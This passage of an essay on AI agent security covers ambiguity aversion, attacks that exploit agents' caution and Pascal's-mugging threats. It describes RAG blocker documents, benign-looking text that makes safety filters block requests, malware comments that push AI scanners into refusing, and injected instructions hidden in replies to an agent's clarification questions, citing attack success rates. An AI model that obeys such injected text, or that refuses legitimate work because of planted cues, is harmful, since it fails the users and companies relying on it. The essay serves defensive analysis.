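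These answers don't show how much the models would give up to avoid ambiguity. An expected utility maximizer who thinks red has a 50% chance in both urns is indifferent between them, so it could pick the known urn every time without giving anything up. The models also bet only on red, but Ellsberg's contradiction requires them to prefer the known urn whichever color they bet on. A better test would lower the number of red balls in the known urn until the model switched. A model that still preferred the known urn with only 15 red balls out of 50 would be giving up a lot to avoid ambiguity.

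Even strong ambiguity aversion may not protect an agent from attack. An agent facing the urn question knows which option has unknown odds, but an injected instruction is designed to look like an ordinary part of the task. An agent that doesn't notice any uncertainty has no reason to be cautious. The attack may also change the agent's goal, in which case its attitude to uncertainty hardly matters. In the Arena, Qwen3 VL was among the more vulnerable models, although smaller related models were among those that preferred the known urn.

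The preference isn't very stable either. When Tak and colleagues altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to imitate sadness, the model chose the unknown urn more often, especially when the stakes were high. A designer who wants an agent to be cautious about payments would do better to test how it handles payments than to rely on how it bets on urns.

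## Whether attackers can exploit caution

False alarms do harm even when nobody causes them on purpose. An attacker can also learn what makes a cautious agent refuse, ask a question or give in, and then trigger that response. The aim might be to get a rival's invoice declined, a malware scan abandoned or a ransom paid.

### Denial of service

Many agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the best matches to a language model. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted "blocker" document can stop such a system from answering a particular question. The attacker might be a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. He may prefer a refusal to a false answer, which users can check, because they have little reason to doubt a refusal.

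The researchers tested six small open models, which usually received five documents per question. Depending on the model and the data, blockers stopped them from answering 28% to 73% of the questions they had answered before. The same blockers worked at most 13% of the time on larger models, but the researchers had not optimized them for those models. Most blockers also read like gibberish, so a filter for unusual text could detect them.

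Resistance to other attacks did not guarantee resistance to blocking. One defense against injected instructions raised the blockers' success rate on Llama-7B from 60% to 80% in a test with 20 questions, while another lowered it to 15%. Of three models compared on a safety benchmark, the one with the highest overall score was the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result makes sense if that model scored well partly because it refuses readily.

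Separate safety filters have the same weakness. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found that adding about 30 characters of innocent-looking text to users' requests made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of them. The attacker in this test knew the filter's parameters and could alter the template that formatted each request, which is much more access than a stranger sending an email would have. When the attacker didn't know the parameters, the attack still worked about 85% of the time on Llama Guard 3 if the text was at the start or end of the request, but less than 16% of the time on GPT-4o.

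*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) combined the two ideas by planting documents that resembled dangerous requests. With one such document per question, GPT-4 refused 79% of the targeted questions in one dataset and about 25% in two others. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers the explanation that safety training can teach a model to associate harmless cues with refusal. An attacker can then trigger refusals by planting such a cue, without asking for anything harmful.

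The models in these experiments are now old, but criminals have since tried the idea. In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script was a request for help with a nuclear weapon, apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read on and miss the malicious code. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) had reported a similar trick in June.

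Adding text to malware to manipulate AI analysis is easy but unreliable. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples containing such text and found that the best techniques helped the attacker in about 35% of test runs. Some of the text only claimed that the file was harmless, so the 35% is not a refusal rate.

How much a refusal helps an attacker depends on what the system does next. If it lets a file through when the scanner refuses, malware authors benefit. If it blocks the file, someone could get a competitor's harmless software blocked by planting a comment in it that makes the scanner refuse. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that planted text could also slow an agent's safety checks by a factor of up to 148, and that dangerous actions then got through in systems that allow an action when the check runs out of resources. Passing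 every refusal to a person is safer, but the wait may give an attacker time to finish, as Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* points out.

### Asking the user

A cautious agent that is unsure what to do can ask its user instead of refusing, but an attacker may be able to alter the answer. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *ASPI*, using 728 scenarios based on AgentDojo.

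Each scenario has two main versions with the same task, attacker goal and scoring. In the first, the user's request is complete and the attack arrives in the output of an ordinary tool. In the second, the researchers have removed one necessary detail from the request, such as a recipient or a date, that the agent cannot find elsewhere. The agent has to ask for it, and the attack arrives in the reply with the missing detail.

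| Model | Attack success, ordinary tool output | Attack success, reply to the agent's question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

The increase could come from the agent's uncertainty or from where the attack appeared. To separate these, the researchers also put the attack in an ordinary tool output after the agent had asked its question. The attack success rate then rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points for the Gemini models and fell for DeepSeek V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the agents' trust in a reply they had requested. The agents often completed both the user's task and the attacker's, as if both were part of the answer.

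The main question about these results is how an attacker would alter the reply to the agent's question. An attacker might manage it if the agent asks in a shared Slack channel or through another agent, but probably not if the user types the answer into a private window. Access to a few replies could still be enough. By these figures, an attacker who could alter replies to o3 one-nineteenth as often as its tool outputs would succeed equally often through either.

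ASPI counts only cases in which the agent asked a question, and the uncertainty always came from the user's request, so it did not test whether an attacker can provoke a question by making a document confusing. Sehwag and colleagues think their rates underestimate attack success in real conversations, which may involve several questions, and they did not test attackers who adapt. Two defenses only partly protected Gemini 3 Flash. A filter reduced the attack success rate from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the agent's tools reduced it to 23.9%.

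A designer could go further by restricting the form of the reply, much as FIDES can accept a bare yes or no from untrusted text. If the agent needs a date, software can delete everything else in the reply. This works less well for open questions, such as what the user wants a letter to say.

### Pascal's mugging

An attacker can also exploit how an agent weighs outcomes by making an extreme promise or threat. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. In the version by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the offer is worth

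$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ quadrillion}}{10 \text{ quadrillion}} - 1 = 99$$

happy days on average. Pascal maximizes expected utility, so he hands over the wallet.

The mugger succeeds because Pascal commits to one probability before hearing the size of the promise. Earlier in the story he was more careful, and thought a large repayment much less likely than a small one. If the probability at least halves whenever the promise doubles, a bigger promise never makes the offer more attractive. But an agent would have to adjust its probabilities this way for every possible promise. When the stakes are huge, even a small error in a tiny probability can matter a lot.

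Threats work the same way. Suppose an email tells an agent to make a payment that scores −990, or the sender will destroy the company's records. Let $L$ be the loss he threatens and $p$ the amount by which refusing raises the chance of that loss. Refusing is worth $-pL$, so an expected utility maximizer pays when

$$L > \frac{990}{p}.$$

The attacker can write any $L$. A maxmin planner makes the same comparison using the highest $p$ in its range, so it gives in to much smaller threats. The table compares an agent that estimates $p$ at one in a million with a maxmin planner whose range is 0% to 1%.

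| Threatened loss | Refusing, expected utility | Choice | Refusing, maxmin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.01 | Refuse | −100 | Refuse |
| 100,000 | −0.1 | Refuse | −1,000 | Pay |
| 1 billion | −1,000 | Pay | −10 million | Pay |

The expected utility maximizer pays once the threatened loss exceeds 990 million points, and the maxmin planner pays once it exceeds 99,000. With a probability range of 0% to 100%, the maxmin planner pays once the loss exceeds 990. Minimax regret offers little protection, since a planner using it with the same range pays once the loss exceeds 1,980.

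All of these figures assume that paying removes the danger. If the sender is just as likely to destroy the records after receiving the money, $p$ is zero and an expected utility maximizer refuses. A maxmin planner also refuses if its worst case includes a sender who takes the money and destroys the records anyway. The agent could also receive another email threatening the same loss if it does pay, as with Nehring's rival gods. An agent that considers only the threat it received is therefore easier to exploit than one that considers what paying would change.

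### Limiting what a threat can change

One remedy is an upper limit on utility, so that no promise or threat can count for more than a fixed amount. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, accepts that this blocks the exploit but finds it arbitrary, and notes that an attacker might offer something that raises the limit itself, such as a longer life. The limit also has to be low enough to block the exploit. In the example, a limit of a million points protects the expected utility maximizer but not the maxmin planner, which needs one below 99,000. If the records are really worth a million points, a limit that low would make the agent spend too little on protecting them.

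Razdan prefers to ignore any outcome less likely than a failure of the agent's own reasoning, which he suggests has a probability of perhaps 1 in 10 billion. With that cutoff, Pascal would keep his wallet, but it would not help against the email, because one in a million is well above it. A higher cutoff would protect against the email but could lead the agent to ignore real risks that add up. Suppose each download has a 1 in 2 million chance of erasing the company's data. Over a million downloads, an agent that ignored this risk would have a 39% chance of losing the data at least once. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* also defends a cutoff, though it describes the choice of one as somewhat arbitrary.

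An agent could instead commit to ignoring all threats, which gives attackers less reason to make them. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this does not solve Bostrom's version, where the mugger promises a reward.

A better remedy for most agents is to keep untrusted text from setting the stakes or the uncertainty set. Suppose the company has backups, so the designer knows that losing the records would score −20,000 at worst. With the same range of 0% to 1%, refusing is worth −200 in the worst case whatever the email threatens, and the maxmin planner refuses. Unlike an artificial limit on utility, this remedy uses the loss the company would actually suffer. It also handles promises, because a reward that appears only in a stranger's email is not counted among the payoffs.

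The drawback is that strangers sometimes report real dangers that the designer left out. A blackmailer may also have evidence, such as a sample of stolen records. The agent shouldn't ignore such an email, but it can have the email investigated without changing the value it assigns to paying. Staff can compare the sample with the company's files.

### Refusal, verification and reversible actions

Refusal is the easiest kind of caution to exploit when it depends on text the attacker can write. An attacker could make genuine invoices look forged and so stop the company from paying any supplier that has changed banks.

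Verification through an independent channel is harder to exploit because the attacker can trigger the check but not determine its result. Calling the number on file loses 2 points on a genuine invoice, but the supplier still gets paid. An independent check for malware is to run the file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. ESET notes that the comment in the Ukrainian script had no effect when the script ran, so it could not have influenced such a test. However, malware can use other tricks to hide its behavior.

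An attacker can still waste the agent's time. If he forges 1,000 invoices in the names of a company's 50 suppliers, calling about every invoice loses a total of 2,000 points. But the agent can call each supplier once to check whether it has changed banks, which reduces the loss to 100 points. Verification fails more seriously if the attacker can change the phone number on file or, as in ASPI, write part of the answer.

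Agents need less caution when their actions can be reversed. If the company can recover most of a stolen payment, cutting the loss to 90 points, verifying is better than paying only when the chance of forgery exceeds about 2.2%, up from 0.2%. An attacker who wants to provoke needless calls then has to create about eleven times as much suspicion.

| Response to a genuine invoice that looks forged | Loss compared with paying | What would let the attacker do more harm |
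|---|---|---|
| Decline | 10 | Making more genuine invoices look forged |
| Verify by phone | 2 | Changing the number on file, or overwhelming the staff with calls |
| Make a recoverable payment | 0 | Forging an invoice that nobody notices until it is too late to recover the money |

Reversible actions are also useful while a check is under way. An agent warned that a credential has leaked could suspend the credential for an hour and contact its owner instead of revoking it. If a needless suspension loses 5 points and a needless revocation loses 100, an attacker has to cause 20 suspensions to do as much damage as one revocation. The agent should limit how often unverified warnings can suspend the same credential, and handle warnings confirmed by the owner separately.
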